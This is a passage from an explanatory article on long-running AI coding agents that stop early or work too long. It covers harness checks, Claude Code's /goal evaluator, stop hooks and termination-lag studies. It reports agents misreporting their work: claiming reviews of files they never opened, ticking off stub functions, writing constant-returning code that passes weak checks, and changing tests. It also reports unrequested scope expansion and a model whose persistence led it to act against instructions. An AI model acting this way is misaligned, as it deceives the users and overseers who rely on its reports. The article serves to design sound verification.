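3. If it fails, the harness sends the reasons to the agent as the next message, which starts a new turn.
4. After a set number of failures, the harness stops and hands the work to a person.

Suppose the agent migrating five endpoints ends its first turn with three done. The check reports that `/search` and `/reports` still call the old API, so the agent migrates them. The check then reports that `/search` returns the same three results for every query, and the agent finds and corrects the wrong address. A bare "continue" might have been enough to fix the first problem, but probably not the second, because it wouldn't have told the agent that `/search` was broken.

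The limit in step 4 keeps an agent from using up its allowance on something it can't do. According to ITHome, Anthropic recommends handing over when two or three automatic continuations leave the agent stuck in the same place. A large job may need many more turns than that, so the harness should count a failure only when the agent has made no progress, for example when the list of problems hasn't got shorter.

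Without an outside check, the agent decides when the work is done. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a toolkit for building on Claude Code's loop, where this is the default. Developers can cap the rounds of tool use or the money spent, but a cap can only end a run sooner. The toolkit labels each run with `success` or the limit it hit. An agent that stops after writing "Next, I'll migrate `/search`" has left work undone but hit no limit, so the toolkit would presumably label its run `success`.

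### Task lists and stop hooks

The simplest check uses a task list. The agent divides the job into items and ticks them off as it works. If it ends its turn with items still open and hasn't explained what is blocking them, the harness sends a message naming those items. In the example ITHome translates, the message lists two unmigrated endpoints and their tests, and includes instructions for the agent to continue or, if it can't, to say where it is stuck.

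Checking the agent's to-do list works well against mid-task stops, because an agent that has announced its next step has usually listed it. It doesn't help when the list is wrong. An agent that has decided to build only three "core" endpoints may list only those three and tick them all. It can also tick `/search` while the function is still a stub. A developer can prevent the first problem by writing the list, but the agent can still tick unfinished items.

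A stop hook can test an agent's work and block the agent from ending its turn if the test fails. Vanik's hook checked only the wording of Claude's last message, but a hook for the migration could start the service and send a request to each endpoint. The result would then depend on the code rather than on the agent's description of it.

Such a script returns the same result each time as long as the project and its environment stay the same, and it uses no model tokens. But someone has to write it, and it checks only what that person thought to include. Because the hook is in a settings file, it applies to every session that file covers. If a developer asks a quick question about `/users` during the migration, Claude might be unable to end its answer until all five endpoints work.

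### What `/goal` can see

Claude Code's `/goal` command, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, doesn't require a script. The user types a condition, and at the end of each turn a small, fast model, by default Claude Haiku, receives the condition and the conversation so far. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, it returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

- **Not yet met.** Claude starts another turn, with the reason as guidance.
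- **Met.** The goal ends, and the transcript records it as achieved.
- **Impossible.** The goal ends, and the transcript records it as failed.

The evaluator can't run commands or open files. It can read the test results in the conversation if Claude has run the tests, but if Claude has only written that they pass, the evaluator has only that claim to judge. It could notice that the test output is missing, but it has little reason to look unless the condition asks for the output. A silent fallback is even harder to detect, because the conversation shows tests that really did pass. When compaction has replaced the output with a summary, the evaluator may be reading the agent's own account of its work.

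The "impossible" verdict gives Claude another way to stop early. If Claude writes that `/reports` can't run on the new API and the evaluator accepts this, the job ends with the endpoint unchanged. The transcript does show a failure and a reason, so the user knows to check. When VentureBeat described the command in May 2026, the evaluator had only two verdicts and couldn't end a job on the grounds that its condition was impossible to meet.

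`/goal` also has a guard against endless loops. If Claude answers the evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool, Claude Code stops the loop and returns control to the user. This catches an agent that argues with the evaluator, but not one that keeps rerunning the same failing test, because running a test is tool use.

Background jobs need separate treatment because an agent may be right to end its turn while one is running. Claude Code postpones the evaluation until a turn ends with nothing running in the background, and gives Claude the job's result as a new turn. After 30 minutes, it can also remind Claude to look for stuck jobs. This addresses the failure in Fei and colleagues' study in which an agent waited for a wake-up that never came. But in a non-interactive session, the reminder arrives only when a turn ends, so an agent that is already idle won't get one.

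VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's equivalent lets the working model decide when it is done, though users can add an evaluator. It says LangGraph and Google's Agent Development Kit leave developers to build their own evaluator. Sean Brownell, a director at the software company Sprinklr, told the site that a separate judge suits migrations and broken test suites, but that people should decide whether the work is done when it needs design judgement.

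### A condition for the five endpoints

"Migrate all the endpoints" is a poor condition because it doesn't say what would prove it. Anthropic recommends one measurable end state, a stated way of showing it, and any limits on what may change along the way. For the migration, that could look like this:

```text
/goal /users, /orders, /invoices, /search and /reports all run on API v2.
After the last edit, show the full output of these commands:
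- `grep -rn "api_v1" src/` prints nothing
- `pytest tests/` exits 0 with no skipped tests
- `./acceptance/run.sh` prints PASS for each of the five endpoints
- `git diff --stat START -- acceptance/` prints nothing
Or stop after 20 turns and list what is unfinished.
```

Naming the endpoints makes it harder for the agent to stop after three. "After the last edit" prevents the agent from relying on a test that passed before a later change broke something. The developer writes the acceptance script before the run and replaces `START` with the commit at which the run begins, so the last command shows whether the agent has altered the script. The script should also check that `/reports` still accepts the old date format. If only the condition mentioned this requirement, the evaluator would have to rely on the agent's claim that it was met.

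Osmani gives a similar prompt for moving payment endpoints to a new client (the code that calls the service). The prompt also requires the agent to delete the old client, which is useful because any endpoint that still depends on it will fail visibly.

Because the 20-turn clause is part of the condition, the evaluator may return "met" when the agent has merely run out of turns. When a goal is marked as achieved, the user should check which half of the condition the agent satisfied. The turn count also comes from Claude's own progress reports, so a harness that must never exceed a limit should count the turns itself.

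### Searching for stubs

A script can search the new code for signs of unfinished work, such as `TODO`, `FIXME`, `NotImplementedError` or "rest of the code here". It can also read the syntax tree and flag functions that contain only `pass` or a comment. This takes seconds and would have caught the original `/search` stub. Some matches will be harmless, such as a comment that predates the agent's work, so the script should compare the project with its starting state.

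But it would miss this:

```python
def search(request):
    results = []
    return {"query": request.query, "results": results, "total": 0}
```

The function has no marker, uses its input and returns data in the right form, but it finds nothing for any search. It will pass a test that checks only the form of the response. Aider's count of syntax-tree nodes worked because it could compare each method's size with that of the old version, but a new function has no old version.

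To catch a function that always returns the same answer, the script has to run it on inputs that should give different answers. It could add a record containing a random word, check that a search for that word returns the record, then check that a search for another random word returns nothing. No fixed reply can pass both tests. Even an agent that had read the script couldn't hard-code the answers, because the words change on each run.

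A migration allows an even better test, because the old version already gives the right answers. The acceptance script can send a few hundred saved requests to the old and new endpoints and compare the responses. This would catch the constant and the fallback that returns sample results, as long as some of the saved requests should return something else. The script needs a copy of the old version outside the agent's folder and exceptions for any changes the developer wants.

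### Feature lists and a separate evaluator

When a job takes several sessions, an agent starting a later one may not know what the original request covered. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes later agents seeing that much of an unfinished web app already existed and declaring the job done.

Anthropic's remedy was to have the first agent turn the request into a file of features before any agent wrote code. For a clone of the company's chat website, the file had over 200 entries. Each entry described one thing a user can do, such as opening a new chat, and the steps for testing it. Each also had a `passes` field, which started as `false`. A later agent can't easily conclude that the app is finished if the file still lists 140 features as failing.

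According to Seven Mental, a Chinese summary of the post, agents could change only the `passes` field in the feature list, and only after testing the feature end to end. The list was in JSON, a strict data format, because models are less likely to edit it casually than ordinary text. These rules protect the requirements, but the agent that writes a feature still decides whether it passes. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, another summary of the post, notes that agents often marked features complete after unit tests while the interface was still broken.

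In March 2026, Anthropic published a sequel that gives this decision to a separate agent. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the app, and an evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would. Before each stage, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, which makes it harder for the generator to set itself an easy target. For an app that makes video games, one stage had 27 test criteria.

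The game maker was also used for the first comparison with a single agent. The single agent's app looked reasonable, but characters didn't respond to the controls. With the full harness, the game was playable, though one level had a wall too high to jump. The harness run cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent's, and First AI Movers' *Harness Design Is Becoming the Real Moat in AI Agents* reports that it took six hours. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the checking, because there was only one run of each kind and the harness added a planner and a far more detailed specification as well as the evaluator.

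A later experiment gives clearer evidence about the evaluator. The generator, running on Claude Opus 4.6, built a browser-based music production program and tested it before handing it over. In the first round, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In the second, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. The generator had missed or accepted these gaps when it checked its own work.

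The evaluator needed a lot of adjustment before it worked this well. In early runs, it found real problems but then dismissed them as minor and approved the app. The engineer repeatedly searched its logs for verdicts he or she disagreed with and rewrote its prompt. Even then, it missed bugs in parts of the app it hadn't explored. It also judged the songs poorly because it couldn't hear them.

### The Ralph loop

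Another design, called the Ralph Wiggum method or Ralph loop, repeatedly restarts the agent on the same task. In the version below, each attempt is a new session with no memory of the previous one, and only the files carry over.

```bash
for attempt in $(seq 1 20); do
    claude -p "$(cat PROMPT.md)"
    ./acceptance/run.sh && exit 0
done
echo "Not finished after 20 attempts"
```

Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening from a bash script and a JSON file. Commercial products mostly make the same pattern easier to recover, secure and monitor.

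Starting a fresh session has two advantages over telling the agent to "continue". The new context contains no earlier claim that everything is finished, and it is almost empty. Anthropic found that compaction alone didn't fix Claude Sonnet 4.5's "context anxiety", so its first harness relied on fresh sessions. Claude Opus 4.5 showed little of this behavior, and Anthropic dropped the fresh sessions.

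The drawback is that each session has to work out again what the others did, which takes time and tokens. A fresh agent is also the most likely to see progress and declare the job done. A Ralph loop therefore needs a list of what remains and a check that doesn't depend on the agent's own judgment. If the script above ended whenever Claude said it was finished, each of the 20 attempts would be another chance to accept a false claim.

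### How often bad work gets through

The effect of a flawed check is easy to calculate. Suppose the agent has stopped with work undone. Let *a* be the probability that the check wrongly accepts it, and *c* the probability that one more turn finishes it. The run ends unfinished straight away with probability *a*. With probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*), the check rejects the work, the next turn fails to finish it, and the run is back where it started. The overall chance *U* of ending unfinished is therefore

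*U* = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)*U*

which gives

*U* = *a* / (1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*))

The second column in the table below shows this result. The other columns show what happens if the harness allows three continuations and then hands the work to a person.

| Check and agent | Ends unfinished, no limit | Wrongly accepted, limit of three | Handed to a person | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.1, *c* = 0.5 | 18% | 17% | 8% | 74% |
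| *a* = 0.4, *c* = 0.5 | 57% | 57% | 2% | 42% |
| *a* = 0.1, *c* = 0.05 | 69% | 32% | 56% | 12% |

A better agent can't make up for a weak check. Even if the agent finished the job every time it was sent back to continue, a share *a* of the unfinished work would still pass the check the first time. With *a* at 0.4, the person hardly ever sees a problem and could easily assume that everything is going well.

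The last row shows why the limit matters. If the agent can rarely do the work, an unlimited loop repeats the check so many times that most runs end in a false acceptance. With the limit, more than half of runs go to a person.

These figures apply only to runs in which the agent stops early. Fei and colleagues found that this happened in 16% of runs on research tasks. At that rate, with *c* at 0.5 and no limit, about 3% of all runs would end unfinished if *a* were 0.1, and about 9% if *a* were 0.4.

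The formula assumes that *a* and *c* stay the same on every turn, that the check's mistakes are independent, that the check always accepts finished work, and that the agent never breaks what it has already done. Real checks tend to miss particular kinds of gap instead of making random mistakes. If a check always catches some kinds and never catches others, repeated attempts give it no extra chances to fail, and *U* is the share it never catches, which is 10% instead of 18%.

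Rejections can also have the opposite effect, because the reasons given reveal what the check looks for. An agent told that `/search` is empty may write a function that returns a constant, and the next check may accept it. Then *a* rises during the run and the formula is too optimistic.

### Is a second opinion better than self-review?

Anthropic says in its guide to Claude Fable 5 that separate verifier agents with fresh context tend to outperform self-critique, but gives no figures. The engineer behind the 2026 harness similarly found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. Both claims come from people who have watched many runs, not from measurements.

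There is good reason to expect the claim to hold, because a fresh agent sees only the request and the result, while the working agent's context also contains its plans, its excuses and its earlier statements that things are going well. But a fresh context alone may not be enough. In Cuadron and Gupta's test, models judged finished code correctly only 53% of the time. If their mistakes were evenly split between good and bad code, *a* would be about 0.47, and the formula would give 64% with *c* at 0.5. The faults in the code often weren't omissions, so this isn't an estimate for stubs. The result does suggest that an evaluator should run the program, as the one that found the dead record button did.

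Running tests helps only if the tests are good, and agents write many of them. A harness that accepts any passing test suite would accept the nearly useless tests that the model in the MONA experiment learned to write. VentureBeat opens its article with a code migration whose pipeline lacked a very basic check, that everything compiles. The pipeline showed green although several pieces had never been compiled, and it took days for anyone to notice.

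Anthropic's advice on when to use a separate evaluator differs by model. It found that Opus 4.6 could handle some tasks alone that Opus 4.5 had needed the evaluator for, and concluded that the evaluator is worth its cost only for work beyond what the model does reliably alone. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model checks its work without being told, and advises developers to remove instructions and older harness steps that add separate verification, because they waste tokens without improving quality.

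That advice may suit ordinary coding tasks, but it's risky for long ones. In OverclaimBench, Opus 5 often claimed a full review after leaving files unopened, so its own checking wasn't a reliable test of whether it had covered everything. Having a second model repeat the whole review may be wasteful, but a script that compares the list of files with the log of what the agent opened takes almost no compute and would have exposed every one of those claims.

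## Can an agent be made too persistent?

Anything that keeps an agent working longer, including a persistence instruction, can also keep it working after the job is done. *Termination Lag*, a study from Pennsylvania State University, measured how long coding agents keep working after fixing a bug. It tested five models on several versions of SWE-bench, a bug-fixing benchmark.

### The steps after the fix

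The researchers put a logging program between the agent and the model. Before passing on each request for a next step, the program saved the agent's patch (the difference between the current code and the original). After the run, the researchers applied the benchmark's tests to every distinct patch. The agent never saw the results, so the measurement couldn't affect its behavior. If the first correct patch appears at step *F* and the agent stops at step *S*, the termination lag is *S* − *F* steps.

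The lag figures in the table below are medians over runs that ended with a correct patch. The last column shows the share of runs that had a correct patch at some point but ended without one.

| Model | SWE-bench version | Lag in steps | Lag as a share of the run | Correct patch lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Verified | 16 | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Multilingual | 18 | 37% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Verified | 57 | 60% | 5% |
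| Laguna-XS.2 | Multilingual | 56 | 54% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Verified | 6 | 36% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Verified | 10 | 54% | not reported |

Agents spent 48% to 63% of these extra steps checking their work by running tests, writing new ones and building the project. They spent another 15% to 29% reading or searching the code. Edits to the source made up only 2% to 6%, except for the fifth model, Seed-OSS, which had harder tasks and spent 19% of its extra steps on edits.

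Because the agents rarely made edits, the correct patch stayed correct to the end in 61% to 96% of runs. In most of the other runs, the agent broke the patch and then repaired it, which happened in 31% of Laguna-XS.2's Multilingual runs.

Stopping each run at its first correct patch would have saved between a third and three-fifths of the steps in a typical successful run, and would have preserved the correct patches that agents later broke. The proportion of tokens saved might be even larger, because the contexts of Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2 grew by 28% to 78% between the first correct patch and the end of the run, and a model processes its whole context at each step.

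An agent can't be sure when it has first reached a correct patch, because it never sees the tests that decide this. Some of the lag between reaching that patch and stopping is spent finding out whether the patch works. If Qwen3-Coder had always submitted its first edit, it would have solved about 36% of the Verified tasks, compared with the 43.8% it did solve. For Laguna-XS.2, the figures are 41% and 56%. Qwen3-Coder's first edit was already correct in 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct patch, but only about 44% of all its runs ever reached one.

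### Why the same agent stops early and late

An agent can stop too early or work too long because its judgment of when it is done is unreliable. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) waited until Qwen3.6-27B's own tests first passed, then asked the model whether it would submit its patch now. It answered yes in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases, although 61% to 72% of the patches it kept working on already passed the hidden tests. A fresh copy of the model, shown only the bug report, the patch and the test output, recommended more work on 160 of 272 patches that were already correct.

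Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped too early in one study and persisted too long in another. It left files unopened in all 40 of its OverclaimBench reviews. In *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), it attempted repair tasks that an outside fault had made impossible, and made an average of more than 40 further tool calls after it had seen enough to know that it needed help. The two studies used different harnesses, but it's hard to call this model simply lazy or simply persistent. A failing command gives an agent an obvious next thing to try, while nothing in a folder of 240 files draws attention to the ones it hasn't opened.

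Pushing such an agent to continue makes it less likely to stop too early but more likely to keep working after it has finished. In the earlier illustration, a model had a 1% chance of wrongly stopping at each natural stopping point. Suppose it also has a 50% chance of stopping at each one after the work is done. With 20 stopping points before the end, it finishes 82% of its runs, and in those it works past one further stopping point on average. If a stronger push to continue divides both chances by four, the model finishes 95% of its runs but works past an average of seven further points. Better judgement would make the model less likely to stop early without making it less likely to stop when the work is done.

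A simple rule can supply some of that judgement. Yang and colleagues replayed recorded runs to see what would have happened if each had stopped once the same patch had passed the agent's own tests twice. In a small harness called mini-SWE-agent, the rule saved 23% of the token cost and solved 1.0 percentage point fewer tasks, though the data couldn't rule out a loss of more than two points. In a larger harness, SWE-agent, it saved 54% but lost 2.8 points. The loss is the product of three numbers:

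- the share of runs that the rule stops (88% in SWE-agent)
- the share of those in which the agent would later have changed its patch (40%)
- the net share of those changes that repair the patch (8%)

Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08 ≈ 0.028. In mini-SWE-agent, the second number was only 10% rather than 40%, so there was less useful work to lose. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, and stopping at the second pass raised the success rate by 0.9 points.

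The researchers also trained Qwen3.6-27B to follow the rule by itself, using its own runs cut off at the second pass. This reduced cost by 30% on average and lowered the share of tasks solved by 1.2 percentage points. When they put the stopping examples at random earlier points, the model solved only 2.2% of the tasks, compared with about 63% before training. This is direct evidence that training examples can teach an agent to quit, though no developer would choose stopping points that way. The study tested only open models, with extended thinking turned off where possible, so larger commercial models may judge their own progress better.

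### Doing more than the user asked

Scope excess, meaning work that the request doesn't cover, is a different kind of persistence. It changes what the user receives, unlike termination lag, which mostly leaves the patch alone. An agent asked to migrate `/search` might also rewrite the paging in `/users` and add a dozen test files. The developer has to review all of it, and the new paging may break something that worked.

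Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1, which sometimes stops too early, can also do more than it was asked. Given an open-ended feature to build, it may fix nearby code, extend behaviour the task didn't mention or commit more tests than the change needs. The company suggests telling the model to report possible extra work as follow-ups instead of doing it, and to add tests only where the task asks for them or the project already keeps tests for similar changes. It also suggests telling the model that these limits apply only to extras and that it should still build everything requested.

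According to Anthropic, this instruction substantially reduced unrequested additions "with no measurable change in task success". The claim is plausible, but the company gives no figures, and the usual measures of success would hardly detect any benefit from the additions. For example, tests for `/search` don't check whether the agent also fixed `/users`. It would be more useful to know whether the instruction made the model skip parts of the request, which a success rate can show only if the tests cover the whole request.

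### Good reasons to stop

An agent is sometimes right to stop with the job unfinished. It may need a decision that only the user can make, be about to take an irreversible step, or depend on something it can't reach, such as a server that is down.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an idea of how often such reasons come up. The company had Claude classify why Claude Code had stopped by itself in a sample of 500,000 completed turns, all from interactive sessions:

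| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that it can recognize some of its own uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that it may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. The largest category, asking the user to choose between options, is also the hardest to judge. An agent may be right to ask which of two databases to use, but it should name a helper function without asking.

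Only 0.8% of tool calls on Anthropic's public API appeared to be irreversible. If these were spread evenly, a job of 200 calls would contain one or two, but they probably cluster in certain jobs, such as sending emails to customers. An agent could therefore ask before each irreversible call and still run most coding tasks without a pause.

The best evidence on blocked resources comes from Chen and colleagues, who added faults to the environment in 102 repair tasks. Only a person could remove some of these faults, such as source files the agent had no permission to edit. Eight models attempted the tasks with a budget of 80 steps. On the faults that needed a person, agents had enough evidence to know this by about step 7.5, but then made 38.9 more tool calls on average. In 34.0% of runs they continued until the harness cut them off. They could instead have submitted the task and marked the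 result as unverified.

Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it, reduced the extra calls to 17.5 and the cut-off runs to 6.7%. It also caused agents to give up too early on some temporary faults, which cleared after two failed calls. They abandoned ten runs with these faults without having written any code. Nine of the ten were GPT-5.6 Terra's, and its success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Instructions to ask for help therefore need to include what the agent should try first.

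An agent that fails to stop can cause problems beyond wasted tokens. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model's persistence led it to act against instructions, and that the company paused internal access to the model and later restored limited access.

### Is some laziness efficient?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends low effort on a first attempt in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*. He points out that people also do less than their best on problems that don't justify their full attention, and writes that "The right amount of lazy is not zero." He quotes a developer, Taelin, who found that Claude Opus 4.6 often delivered a careless, buggy solution at first. When Taelin told it that it had been lazy and should now do the job properly, it did so flawlessly. This is one person's experience, but it suggests the model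 could have done the work the first time.

Starting with a lazy attempt can cost less. Suppose a quick attempt costs $1 and works 80% of the time, while a careful one costs $4 and always works. Trying the quick one first, and the careful one only after a failure, costs $1.80 on average (1 + 0.2 × 4).

That calculation assumes the user notices every failure. If the user notices only half of them, and each missed failure costs $50, the average cost rises to $6.40, and it is cheaper to start with the careful attempt. So the saving depends on the agent reporting its work honestly. An agent that presents quick code as finished, instead of saying "this is a quick version, and I haven't tested paging", keeps the user from deciding whether to pay for more. This is why Anthropic's text for Fable 5.1 leaves any reduction in scope to the user.

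OverclaimBench showed that agents often fail to give that report. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents that openly handed over a blocked task nearly always named the fault in their notes to the person taking over, but an AI judge found that 35.7% of those notes didn't fully explain what the agent had already done and checked. A user who wants low effort can also ask for it, by choosing a lower effort setting or requesting a rough draft.

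### How much an unfinished job costs

Whether an agent should continue depends on what failure would cost the user. Let *g* be the chance that further work repairs an unfinished job, *b* the chance that it breaks a finished one, *L* the loss from a failed job and *c* the cost of the extra steps. Continuing is worthwhile if

(*g* − *b*) × *L* > *c*

This is the same stopping condition as under a length penalty, with the user's actual costs in place of the penalty. Based on Yang and colleagues' figures, *g* − *b* after an agent's tests have passed twice is roughly 3.2% in SWE-agent (0.40 × 0.08) and 0.7% in mini-SWE-agent (0.10 × 0.07).

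Suppose the rest of the run would cost $1. A developer has asked for a chart to use once, and if it's wrong, he will notice and spend $5 worth of time getting it fixed. At SWE-agent's 3.2%, continuing saves him 16 cents on average, so the agent should stop. If the agent is instead migrating `/invoices`, and a fault would send customers wrong bills and cost $5,000 to fix, continuing saves an average of $160 in SWE-agent and $35 in mini-SWE-agent, so the agent should continue in both. The percentages come from one model fixing bugs, so they only illustrate the method.

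The same study found that the best stopping point moves in this way. In SWE-agent, stopping at the first passing test was best when a solved task was worth up to 300,000 tokens. At 10 million tokens, it was better to wait until the same patch had passed four or five times. But a high *L* justifies more work only if the work is likely to help. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stopping at the first pass was best at every value tested, because its later changes did more harm than good.

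An agent can learn something about *g* and *b* from its tests, but it usually has to guess *L*. The code for `/invoices` may look much like the code for `/search`, and nothing in either file shows that `/invoices` will send bills to customers tonight. The developer can tell the agent this in the request.
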